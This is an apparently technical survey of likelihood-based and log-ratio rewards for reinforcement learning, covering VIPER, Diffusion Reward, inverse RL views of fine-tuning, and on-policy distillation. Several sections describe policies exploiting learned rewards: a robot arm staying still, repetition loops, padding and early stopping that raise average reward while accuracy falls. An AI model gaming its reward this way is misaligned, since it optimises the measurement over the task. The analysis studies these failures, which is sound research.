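Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, built such a reward and called it VIPER. They collected videos of experts, which were mostly agents already trained on the true task reward, and compressed each frame into a grid of discrete codes. They then fitted a transformer to predict the codes of each frame from the frames before it. During training, the policy acts, the environment produces a new frame $x_{t+1}$, and the reward is

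$$r_t = \log p_{\text{MLE}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of past frames the model can use, and $\beta$ is now the weight on an exploration bonus. Computing the reward does not require a record of the experts' actions.

Escontrela and colleagues derived the bonus from the reverse KL. They point out that a model fitted to handwritten digits often gives its highest probability to a blank image, the visual counterpart of an empty output, and that the agent should therefore match the distribution of videos instead of seeking the most likely one. Their derivation uses the entropy of the videos the agent produces, but in practice they substituted existing exploration rewards, which give the agent more reward for reaching situations that are new or that a set of predictive models disagrees about. These rewards tend to shrink as situations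 become familiar, so unlike a true entropy bonus, they don't maintain variety permanently.

They tested VIPER on 28 tasks, with no access to the true reward during training:

| Tasks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah | 15 | Close to the experts |
| Atari games | 7 | Approached an agent trained on the game score |
| Simulated robot arm | 6 | Better than an agent trained on the task's own sparse reward |

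VIPER also outperformed a method that trains a discriminator to tell the agent's behaviour from the experts'. One policy learned to do a task with one robot arm when the video model had seen only a different arm do it. These are strong results for a plain likelihood reward, but the expert videos came from the same simulators in which the agents trained, and Escontrela and colleagues acknowledge that such videos are hard to obtain in the real world. When they removed the exploration bonus in tests on the simulated bodies, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

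### Staying still and unfamiliar scores

The robot arm at first learned to do almost nothing. Escontrela and colleagues found that the video model gave high likelihood to videos in which the arm stayed still. They suggest this happened because the frame rate was high and the arm accelerated slowly in the demonstrations. Neighbouring frames were therefore nearly identical, and predicting no change was usually very accurate. They fixed this by fitting the model, and calculating the reward, on every fourth frame.

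Suppose the picture changes once in every four frames, at a moment the model can't predict, so the model gives "no change" a probability of 0.75. An agent that never moves earns $\log 0.75 = -0.29$ per frame, while one that moves exactly as the expert does earns -0.56 on average. Inaction beats the expert for the same reason that an empty output beats a good answer, because it avoids dividing probability among alternatives. Using only every fourth frame can fix this, since the expert's picture has always changed between those frames and staying still becomes very improbable.

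Some design choices made this worse. Escontrela and colleagues expect stationary behaviour on many tasks if the model scores each frame without any earlier ones. Agents also often stayed in a fixed pose when a substitute model measured prediction error instead of calculating a probability. Fitted video models can be prone to repetition before any policy exploits it. *RLVR-World* (2025) reports that one model trained by likelihood had a repetition rate of 48.6% in its multi-step predictions, and that further training on measures of picture accuracy cut this to 9.9%.

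The video model's likelihood depends on everything in the frame. In Pong, the score takes up little of the picture and doesn't affect how to play the next ball, but it disrupted the reward. The expert videos always showed the opponent's score as zero. Once the opponent scored during training, every later frame contained a number that had never appeared there in those videos, so the reward became noisy and the agent played erratically. Hiding the scoreboard from the model made the policies more stable.

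Escontrela and colleagues also warn that in unpredictable environments an agent may favour situations that the video model predicts with high confidence, even if they are worse for the task. Unlike the problem with the still arm, this one would remain with a perfectly fitted model, because the score depends on how many things could plausibly happen next.

Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, tested how well VIPER's reward works when the learning agent looks different from the expert in the reference videos. VIPER still worked reasonably well when the agent was a different colour, but its performance collapsed when the agent had a thicker body. Their own method, which translates the agent's frames into the expert's appearance before calculating the likelihood, beat VIPER on most tasks. They also found that removing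 the exploration bonus improved some tasks and badly hurt others, including the running cheetah. Equal weighting was the most consistent choice.

### Diffusion Reward and later alternatives

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, argue that VIPER's likelihoods are unreliable on complicated manipulation tasks. Its scores dropped sharply on expert videos that the model hadn't been fitted to, although the behaviour in them was just as good. They switched to a diffusion model, which generates a frame by gradually removing noise, and changed what the reward measures. Their model looks at the recent frames $h$ and generates its own prediction $z$ of the next one. The reward is an estimate of

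$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\log p(z \mid h)\right]$$

which is the negative entropy of the model's predictions. This entropy belongs to the video model, and the reward favours keeping it low, whereas an entropy bonus favours keeping the policy's entropy high. The idea is that after expert-like behaviour the model is sure what comes next, and after clumsy behaviour its predictions scatter. In a check on seven tasks, predictions did vary least after expert frames and more as the share of random actions grew.

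Diffusion Reward improved on the best alternative by 38% across seven gripper tasks and by 35% across three tasks with a robotic hand. VIPER did worse than a reward for novelty alone, partly because its log-likelihoods varied so much in scale that they outweighed the exploration bonus. Standardising them helped, but VIPER still did worse. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also tried each kind of reward with each kind of video model, and found that both the diffusion model and the entropy-based reward contributed to the gain.

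Those experiments reveal little about how the learned reward would perform alone, because every method also received a true signal for completing the task, and Diffusion Reward weighted the novelty bonus at 95% and its own standardised score at 5%. Performance fell significantly without the novelty bonus, although Diffusion Reward turned it off in one task, spinning a pen, because it could lead the hand to drop the pen. A reward for predictable futures also seems open to the problem that Escontrela and colleagues describe, since the future of a robot standing still is very predictable.

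Some later methods use the generated video as a target instead of a source of probabilities. *TeViR* (2025) compares what the agent sees with a video generated from a text description of the task. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) fits a model to successful demonstrations, uses it to predict how the scene should change over the next few frames, and compares that prediction with the actual change. The reward is the agreement in direction multiplied by the agreement in size, minus a penalty of up to 0.3 when the sizes differ. A perfect match scores 1. A robot that doesn't move scores about -0.3, because there is no direction to compare and the size of the change is wrong.

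## Scoring against a baseline model

A developer can also score a text by how much more probable it is under the fitted model than under a baseline model. This is the log-ratio reward:

$$r(y) = \log p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

Faults that the two models share, such as assigning a high probability to stopping early, largely cancel in the log-ratio. Li, Vu and colleagues used this reward to improve fine-tuned models, and they justify it by arguing that supervised fine-tuning has already learned a reward. But their proof is about the plain log-probability, which made models worse in their experiments. The log-ratio did better, although it can give its highest scores to text that is almost impossible under both models.

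### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behaviour to infer a reward that would explain it. Researchers usually put fine-tuning in a different category. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), for example, treats it as behaviour cloning, which copies the expert's choices without inferring a reward that would explain them.

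Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every output had a reward of zero, any behaviour would be optimal. The maximum-entropy version of the method narrows the choice by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus entropy. Such an expert produces each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so an output whose reward is one nat higher appears about 2.7 times as often.

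The same idea works token by token. Let $s$ be the input and prefix, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward for choosing token $a$ plus the best total available afterwards, counting both reward and entropy. The value of $s$ is $V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, and the expert's policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

This is the softmax that language models use, so a model's scores can serve as $Q$ and the logarithm of the softmax's denominator can serve as $V$.

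### Fine-tuning as reward learning

Inverse soft Q-learning is a method that searches for $Q$ directly. Its simplest version maximises

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right]$$

where the averages are over reference outputs and their inputs. Each term in the sum is the reward for one token, and $V(s_0)$ is the best total that any policy could achieve. The method therefore prefers a reward under which the reference outputs do nearly as well as possible.

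Li, Vu and colleagues prove that maximising $J$ is the same as maximum likelihood. They add and subtract $V(s_t)$ at every token. Each $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$ is the log-probability of a token. The remaining differences $V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$ sum to $V(s_0)$, because the value after the final token is zero, and the last term of $J$ cancels this $V(s_0)$. $J$ therefore equals the log-likelihood of the reference outputs.

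The same algebra splits a token's log-probability into a reward and a difference of values:

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The table does this for "The ferry sank", using the earlier token probabilities (0.9, 0.1 and 0.5) and two invented sets of values for the three prefixes. Both sets are compatible with these probabilities, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores after a prefix changes that prefix's value without changing the probabilities.

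| Token | Log-probability | Reward with values 5, 4, 2.5 | Reward with values 5, 1, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | -0.11 | 0.89 | 3.89 |
| ferry | -2.30 | -0.80 | -3.80 |
| sank | -0.69 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| Total | -3.10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

In both cases the total reward is the text's log-probability plus 5, the value of the input. So the probabilities determine how whole outputs compare but not how much each token contributed. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims that the recovered reward is unique because it is the smallest one that fits the data, but preferring the smallest is a convention, and the data don't show that the expert's reward was small.

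For complete outputs, the recovered reward is therefore the plain likelihood reward plus a constant that depends only on the input. In the worked example, the empty output still ranks first.

### What the proof assumes

Some of the proof's conditions are easy to meet: later rewards must count as much as earlier ones, the size of the reward must carry no extra penalty, and choosing a token must only append it to the text.

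The demanding condition is that the reference outputs are near-optimal, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also lists as an assumption of this line of work. In the maximum-entropy setting, this means that people write each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The reward is then $\log p_{\text{human}}$ plus a constant. This is again Pang and He's definition of quality, so common misconceptions still receive a high reward.

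Li, Vu and colleagues also prove a bound showing that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward. The bound requires a strictly positive penalty on the reward and gets tighter as the penalty gets stronger. The equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without this penalty, so the bound doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

The theory assumes that the expert values entropy, but a policy trained with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would only reproduce the fitted model. Any improvement therefore requires changing the objective, which is a further departure from the theory.

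Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already tested how informative such rewards are. They rewrote inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood plus a penalty on the squared reward of each reference token, so a penalty weight of zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. They then had models generate summaries, translations and solutions to school mathematics problems, and compared the recovered rewards with standard quality measures. For ordinary fine-tuning, the rank correlations between rewards and quality were all between -0.05 and 0.04. With the penalty and some of the model's own outputs mixed into training, they ranged from 0.17 for mathematics to 0.65 for summaries.

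These results suggest that fitting references alone teaches a model little about which of its own outputs are good. But the test may be somewhat unfair to ordinary fine-tuning, because the correlations appear to pool outputs for different inputs. The arbitrary constant for each input could then hide a relationship that exists among outputs for the same input.

### Subtracting a half-trained model

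Li, Vu and colleagues avoid maximising the raw log-probability because it favours short outputs. They subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward then measures what changed during the second half. Their algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a base model on the reference outputs and save a checkpoint halfway through.
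2. Freeze the checkpoint and the final model, and start the policy as a copy of the final model.
3. Have the policy answer prompts from the same dataset.
4. Give each token its log-probability under the final model minus its log-probability under the checkpoint.
5. Credit each token with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, and raise the probability of tokens in proportion to that sum.

They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, whose reference answers come largely from other language models. GPT-4o then compared the trained policies with the fine-tuned models on three sets of instructions, where a win rate of 50% means no change. The table gives scores out of 10 for a fourth set, MT-Bench, and also includes their test of the raw log-probability as a reward.

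| Base model and reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | LIMA win rate | MT-Bench score (fine-tuned model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, log-ratio | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% | 6.01 (5.74) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, raw | 49.8% | 46.4% | 46.0% | 5.67 (5.74) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, log-ratio | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% | 7.29 (6.83) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, raw | 46.6% | 44.9% | 45.7% | 6.59 (6.83) |
| Mistral-7B, log-ratio | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 5.65 (5.23) |
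| Mistral-7B, raw | 44.5% | 40.3% | 42.7% | 5.14 (5.23) |
| Gemma-3-4B, log-ratio | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% | 5.54 (5.32) |
| Gemma-3-4B, raw | 50.6% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 5.26 (5.32) |

The log-ratio improved every model on every test, without new prompts or ratings. It also had higher win rates than two other methods that learn only from reference outputs. The raw log-probability, the reward that the proof supports, made the models worse in 15 of 16 comparisons. The log-ratio's success is therefore not evidence for the theory. Subtracting the checkpoint's log-probability subtracts a second recovered reward, and the best policy for the difference can be quite unlike the best policy for either reward.

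A checkpoint from about halfway through training worked best as the baseline. Li, Vu and colleagues suggest that an earlier checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy, while a later one is so similar to the final model that little signal remains.

Giving the whole reward at the end of the text lowered all three win rates below 50% for Mistral-7B, though it still beat fine-tuning for the other models. On average, the two versions push the policy in the same direction because a token can't affect earlier rewards, but leaving those rewards out makes the updates less noisy.

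In an example from the paper, a solution to a wage problem multiplies by 2.2 where it should multiply by 1.2. The wrong digit gets a low reward and the surrounding tokens are barely affected. One example can't establish that the reward usually identifies errors, especially since the theory doesn't determine how the reward is divided among tokens.

Li, Vu and colleagues say that the baseline cancels the bias towards short outputs, but it may introduce a mild bias towards long ones. At the start of training the policy is the fitted model, so the average log-ratio at each token, given the tokens before it, equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{MLE}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$. This is never negative, so on average another token adds to the reward. If GPT-4o's judgements favour longer answers, part of the gain could come from length.

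### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached the same equivalence a few months earlier in *Generalist Reward Models*. They call the recovered reward endogenous because a developer can extract it from an existing model without further training.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the better response in each pair from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-built reward models scored 70.1%, and the best method that prompts the same Qwen model for a judgement scored 64.6%. Qwen's accuracy was 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat, but only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The model had also been trained on preferences, so the result doesn't show that predicting text is enough.

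Their experiments also depart from the theory by discounting later tokens. In the RM-Bench test, each token's reward counted 7% less than the one before, down to a minimum weight of 3%. With discounting, the values no longer cancel. At a discount of 5% per token, the two sets of rewards for "The ferry sank" total 1.76 and 1.91, although the probabilities are identical. Li, Vu and colleagues tried several discounts with their own reward and got the best results without any.

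Li, Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward. Its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Their 5% discount per token gives the first 60 tokens about 95% of the weight in a long response, so the reward depended mostly on how solutions began. The sharpening experiments on mathematics would also lead us to expect gains of this kind.

They offer a theoretical reason to expect improvement. If $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability, their upper bound on the fitted model's shortfall from the expert grows with $\varepsilon$ times the square of the text's length, while the bound for the policy trained on its reward grows with $\varepsilon$ times the length. But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller shortfall. And $\varepsilon$ is infinite whenever the fitted model gives some probability to a token that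 people never write, as softmax models always do. In the worked example, the theorem holds even though its policy would return an empty output every time.

### What the log-ratio scores highest

Suppose the reward has a weight $\lambda$ and the policy pays a penalty for its KL divergence from the baseline model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\lambda \log \frac{p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

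Collecting terms gives a reward of $\lambda \log p_{\text{MLE}} + (1-\lambda) \log p_{\text{base}}$ with an entropy bonus of weight 1. As in the earlier derivation, the best policy is proportional to the exponential of that reward, which is $p_{\text{MLE}}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\, p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same solution.

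At $\lambda = 1$ the baseline drops out and the best policy is the fitted model. Above 1, the exponent on $p_{\text{base}}$ is negative, so the policy favours outputs that are improbable under the baseline. Adding a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from $p_{\text{MLE}}$ doesn't avoid this, because the solution has the same form, with $\lambda = 1 + 1/\beta$, which is always above 1.

In the worked example, suppose the half-trained model assigns a total probability of 50% to the good answers, 2% to the empty output, and one in a billion to one strange bad output. It spreads the rest evenly over the other bad outputs.

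| Output | Baseline probability of each | Fitted probability of each | Log-ratio | Share at $\lambda=2$ | Share at $\lambda=3$ | Share at $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 good answers | 0.0005 | 0.00095 | 0.64 | 99.5% | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| Empty output | 0.02 | 0.01 | -0.69 | 0.3% | 0.06% | Under 0.01% |
| 39,999 other bad outputs | 0.000012 | 0.000001 | -2.48 | 0.2% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
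| Strange output | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.06% | 22.6% | 99.4% |

Scoring against the baseline solves the original problem. Fine-tuning made the empty output less probable, so it now scores well below a good answer. But the strange output scores highest because its probability rose a thousandfold, even though the fitted model would still produce it only once in a million attempts. A plain likelihood reward would have ranked it far below the good answers.

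Li, Vu and colleagues set their KL weight to 0.00001, which puts $\lambda$ at 100,000 or more. A penalty this small would have almost no effect at the optimum. Their policies probably stayed reasonable because training was short and started from the fitted model, which seldom writes strange outputs. Their win rates therefore give little information about the effects of longer training. In *REOPD*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that scaling up a log-ratio reward can push training towards extreme ratios. In their experiments, which used models trained by reinforcement learning as $p_{\text{MLE}}$, accuracy peaked at a $\lambda$ of 1.25 for mathematics and 1.5 for code.

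*Contrastive Decoding* (2022) addresses the same problem in text generation. Its method picks tokens by the log-ratio of their probabilities under a strong and a weak model. Implausible tokens can score highly on this ratio, so the method first discards tokens that are improbable under the strong model. A developer could do something similar with complete outputs. In the worked example, rejecting every output less than a hundredth as probable as the fitted model's top output would remove the strange output and the 39,999 others. The log-ratio would then correctly rank the good answers above the empty one.

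### How much the safety bound allows

Li, Vu and colleagues derive a condition under which a higher measured reward guarantees a higher true reward. If training raises the measured total by $m$, the true total rises by at least

$$m - 2H\,\lVert r - \hat r \rVert_\infty$$

where $H$ is the maximum number of tokens and the last factor is the largest error in the reward for any token after any prefix. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.1 nats, the subtracted term is $2 \times 500 \times 0.1 = 100$ nats. The measured reward would have to rise by more than 100 nats per output before the bound promised any improvement.

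An error of 0.1 is also optimistic. If the checkpoint gives a token a probability of 0.001, subtracting the baseline changes the reward by 6.9 nats. A developer can't measure the largest error on the reference outputs, because it may occur after a prefix that nobody has written.

The bound is more useful for small updates. The factor of 2 allows for a new policy whose probability doesn't overlap with the old one's at all. If the two policies differ by only 10% of their probability at each position, the same argument gives a slack of 10 nats.

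### Probabilities compared with a separate reward head

A developer can also build a reward model by giving a language model a reward head, a small set of weights that turns the network's internal representation of the whole response into one number. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with a log-ratio reward whose baseline was the model before training. Both designs used the same initial language models, training data and loss.

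In a controlled test by Razin and colleagues, a reward head and a log-ratio reward both learned to rank four responses that agreed with a statement above four that disagreed, with perfect accuracy. When the responses were paraphrased, the reward head still ranked them all correctly, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. It had learned to favour particular words, and it almost always scored the paraphrases that disagreed above those that agreed.

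Their explanation is that similar words compete for probability. Raising the probability of "yes" after some prefix lowers the probability of the alternatives, and the most likely alternatives often mean the same thing. A reward head has no such competition, so if the network represents two responses similarly, raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other.

Tests on larger datasets showed a less extreme version of this, with an important exception:

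| Training data | Test | Reward head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

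The log-ratio was clearly better when rewards trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. They ruled out some other explanations for its weaknesses. Removing the baseline didn't close the gap, and a log-ratio reward can recognise good answers even if its model doesn't generate them. On a graph puzzle, it identified correct solutions 99.3% of the time, although its model never produced one.

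These rewards learned from preferences, which are pairs of responses with one marked as better. The reward in Dense-Path REINFORCE learns only from reference outputs, so no rejected response pushes a probability down. It still seems likely to have the same weakness, because fine-tuning on "yes" also takes probability from its synonyms. But the 2% result may overstate the weakness in this case. A developer could check by paraphrasing some reference outputs and comparing their log-ratios with those of the originals.

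Another option is to train a separate reward model on the reference outputs. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) alternates between updating a reward model and training the policy on its scores. This takes more computation than using a fitted model's scores as the reward. However, unlike the log-ratio between two frozen models, which stays fixed even when the policy exploits it, the reward can change as the policy's outputs change.

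## Scoring each token with a teacher model

On-policy distillation uses a log-ratio reward whose baseline is the policy itself instead of a frozen model. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a fixed model, called the teacher, gives a probability for each token in it. The reward for a token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student:

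$$a_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Training makes a token more probable when $a_t$ is positive and less probable when it is negative.

Subtracting the student's log-probability works like an entropy bonus of weight 1, so in theory the best policy is the teacher. With the fitted model from the worked example as the teacher, a student that always returns an empty output scores $\log 0.01 - \log 1 = -4.61$, while a copy of the teacher averages zero. Under the plain likelihood reward, the empty-output student scored higher, at -4.61 compared with -7.21 for the copy.

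*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose training included this method. It takes little compute because the teacher only reads the student's answer, in a single pass, and every token gets its own reward. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) quotes results from Qwen3's developers, in which reinforcement learning took a model to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation took it to 74.4% in 1,800.

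The same article describes using the method to undo damage from fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought the score back to 83%, and the fine-tuned model kept what it had learned about the company.

### What the teachers learned from

Few of the teachers in these experiments are fitted models in the sense used so far. The closest is OpenThinker3-7B, which Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used as a mathematics teacher in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked answers, but another language model wrote those answers. It also inherits Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's earlier training.

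Most of the other teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, either directly or by distillation from another model. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used two that were trained with it directly, JustRL-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Qwen3's developers distilled Qwen3-8B, which several studies use, from larger models trained with reinforcement learning. The log-probabilities of all these teachers therefore carry some information from whatever checked the answers during that training, which a model fitted only to reference outputs lacks. So good results with these teachers are weak evidence that likelihood under a fitted model measures quality.

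The student gained more of its teacher's ability when the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, closing 88% of the gap to the teacher's 39.3%. With OpenThinker3-7B, it rose from 28.2% to 36.4%, closing 29% of the gap to the teacher's 56.0%. The two studies used different tests and model sizes, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason. Each teacher started from the same model as its student, but fine-tuning on long worked answers probably moved OpenThinker3-7B further from that starting point.

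Formatting also held back the OpenThinker3-7B student. The student and teacher could split the opening reasoning tag into different tokens, so the student lost reward for writing the same text the teacher would have written. When Fu and colleagues excluded such tokens from training, accuracy reached 40.7%.

### The claim that the reward is unhackable

Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable", in the sense that low reverse KL always means "a high probability of desirable behavior from the teacher model's point of view". But the teacher's probabilities don't necessarily reflect quality. The per-token average that developers usually watch also differs from the KL over whole answers, which is low only if the student writes much as the teacher does.

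Cui and colleagues compared a successful run with one that collapsed, using the second pair of models from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation*. They tested both on 90 problems from three years of AIME.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Outputs that hit the length limit | Outputs with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
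| Its student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The second student developed faults that its teacher almost never shows. Accuracy still rose a little, and the loss and average reward settled as smoothly as in the successful run, so the collapse could not have been detected from either of them.

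The fault was visible in the rewards before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained student's answers by average reward. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the higher-scoring answers were more often correct and tended to be shorter. With Qwen3-4B, the highest-scoring answers were unusually long and repetitive, and almost none were correct. Two larger Qwen3 teachers showed a similar pattern.

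Even the successful runs seem to have changed only how often the student wrote particular kinds of answer. Cui and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from the original student, checked some by hand, and found no problem that only the distilled student could solve. They acknowledge searching more thoroughly for the original student's successes than for the distilled student's. If the method works by amplifying what the student already writes, a few repetitive answers with high rewards could start a collapse.

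*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) reports the same problem in distilling Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The share of outputs containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Average output length across nine sets of mathematics problems grew from 13,465 to 22,395 tokens, while average accuracy stayed at 6.9%.

Fu and colleagues saw loops with OpenThinker3-7B as the teacher, so the problem can also occur when a teacher's last stage of training was fine-tuning on worked answers. Their student kept writing after reaching an answer, repeated "wait", and in one case drifted into malformed text in another language. The teacher still assigned a high probability to many of these tokens. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happened. Fu and colleagues also note that Gu and colleagues reported repetition in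 2024 with MiniLLM, an early on-policy distillation method.

### Why a loop scores well

The student chooses the prefix, and the teacher supplies only the probabilities of the next token. Thinking Machines Lab gives an example where this matters, although its article uses the example to show that the method works. The student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The answer is none, because they melt, but the student treats the question as arithmetic. Tokens that begin the misleading steps get large penalties, but the wrong final answer gets none, because it is predictable from the reasoning before it.

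This effect is much stronger when the student's output loops. Yu and colleagues extracted repeated phrases from the student's outputs, built prefixes containing different numbers of repetitions, and compared the student's and teacher's predictions for the same tokens after each prefix. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. The teacher's entropy also fell, which means its predictions were concentrating on continuing the loop.

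They also tested whether the teacher, Qwen3-8B, would break out of a loop. They cut off repetitive answers 200 tokens after the loop began and had the teacher write 256 more tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. It continued the loop in 93% of cases.

After any given prefix, the student's average reward is minus the reverse KL between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, so it is never above zero. A student that imitates its teacher imperfectly loses a little reward on nearly every ordinary token. At 0.1 nats per token, it loses 100 nats over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If a loop reduces the loss per token 63-fold, it loses about 1.6 nats over 1,000 tokens of repetition. The robot arm that stayed still benefited in a similar way, because its next frame was also easy to predict.

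### Padding and truncation

Averaging rewards over the length of an answer creates two more shortcuts, which *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes. One is to pad the answer with filler. If a wrong 200-token solution has a total reward of -100, its average is -0.5 per token. Adding 1,800 tokens of filler with rewards near zero raises the average to about -0.05.

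The other shortcut is to stop early. An opening such as "We are given the problem" is easy to predict and can score well, while the reasoning after it risks large penalties. A student that writes the opening and stops can therefore have a better average than one that attempts the problem. Wang and colleagues observed both shortcuts in training, with different pairs of models, and in each case the average reward rose while accuracy fell.

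Whether the student is rewarded for padding depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If each token receives only its own reward, earlier tokens gain nothing from the filler that follows. But if the algorithm divides an answer's update by the answer's length, padding still reduces the penalty for the mistake. In the example above, it would cut the weight of each token in the wrong solution to a tenth.

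### Credit, capacity or sampling

At the optimum, the student would match the teacher and rarely loop. The collapse must therefore happen because something prevents training from reaching that optimum.

One possible cause is the way developers assign credit. The exact gradient of the reverse KL over whole answers credits each token with its own reward and all later ones, but the usual update uses only the token's own reward. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, note that this treats the prefixes as fixed, as if the student had no influence over which ones it reaches. When a token leads into a loop, its credit therefore doesn't reflect the rewards of the tokens that follow.

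But adding the later rewards might not help. The token that starts a repetition loop would then receive thousands of rewards near zero, while a token that starts a real attempt would receive many negative ones. Thinking Machines Lab found that counting later rewards did not improve performance. It also makes updates noisier: Fu and colleagues derive a worst-case bound on the variance that grows with the fourth power of the answer's length, compared with the square for the usual update. They tested both updates in a toy task where a tiny network moves a point along a line. The point moved towards its target with immediate rewards, but often drifted elsewhere when all later rewards were counted. The task contains nothing like a repetition loop, so we can't infer much from it about whether counting later rewards would prevent one.

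The usual update also has the right optimum, because a student that matches the teacher after every prefix it can reach writes exactly as the teacher does. Immediate credit may make that optimum harder to reach, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Limited capacity is a more fundamental problem, because if the student can't match the teacher, even the exact objective may favour loops. Suppose the teacher falls into a loop early in one answer out of a thousand, and one student copies only those answers. Its reverse KL over whole answers is $\log 1000 = 6.9$ nats, however long the loops are. Another student writes proper answers of 3,000 tokens but differs from the teacher by 0.01 nats per token, so its reverse KL is 30 nats. The looping student has the lower reverse KL unless the other student gets below 0.0023 nats per token. If the looping answers are 8,000 tokens long, 6.9 nats is less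 than 0.001 nats per token, which would look like almost perfect agreement with the teacher.

The most direct evidence is against sampling. The student learns only about tokens that it writes, so it may never discover what the teacher would have written instead. Yu and colleagues looked at positions, outside loops, where the teacher's most probable token was not among the student's top 16. The student gave that token a median probability of about 0.0002. At 95.5% of these positions, four samples from the student had less than a 1% chance of including it.

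More samples would help only slowly, because reverse KL weights each token by its probability under the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.0002, the reward for writing it is 8.4 nats, but its weighted contribution is only 0.0017. Zhang and colleagues show that this weighting remains even when the reverse KL is calculated over the whole vocabulary without sampling, so the student can learn to avoid its own token without learning the one the teacher prefers.

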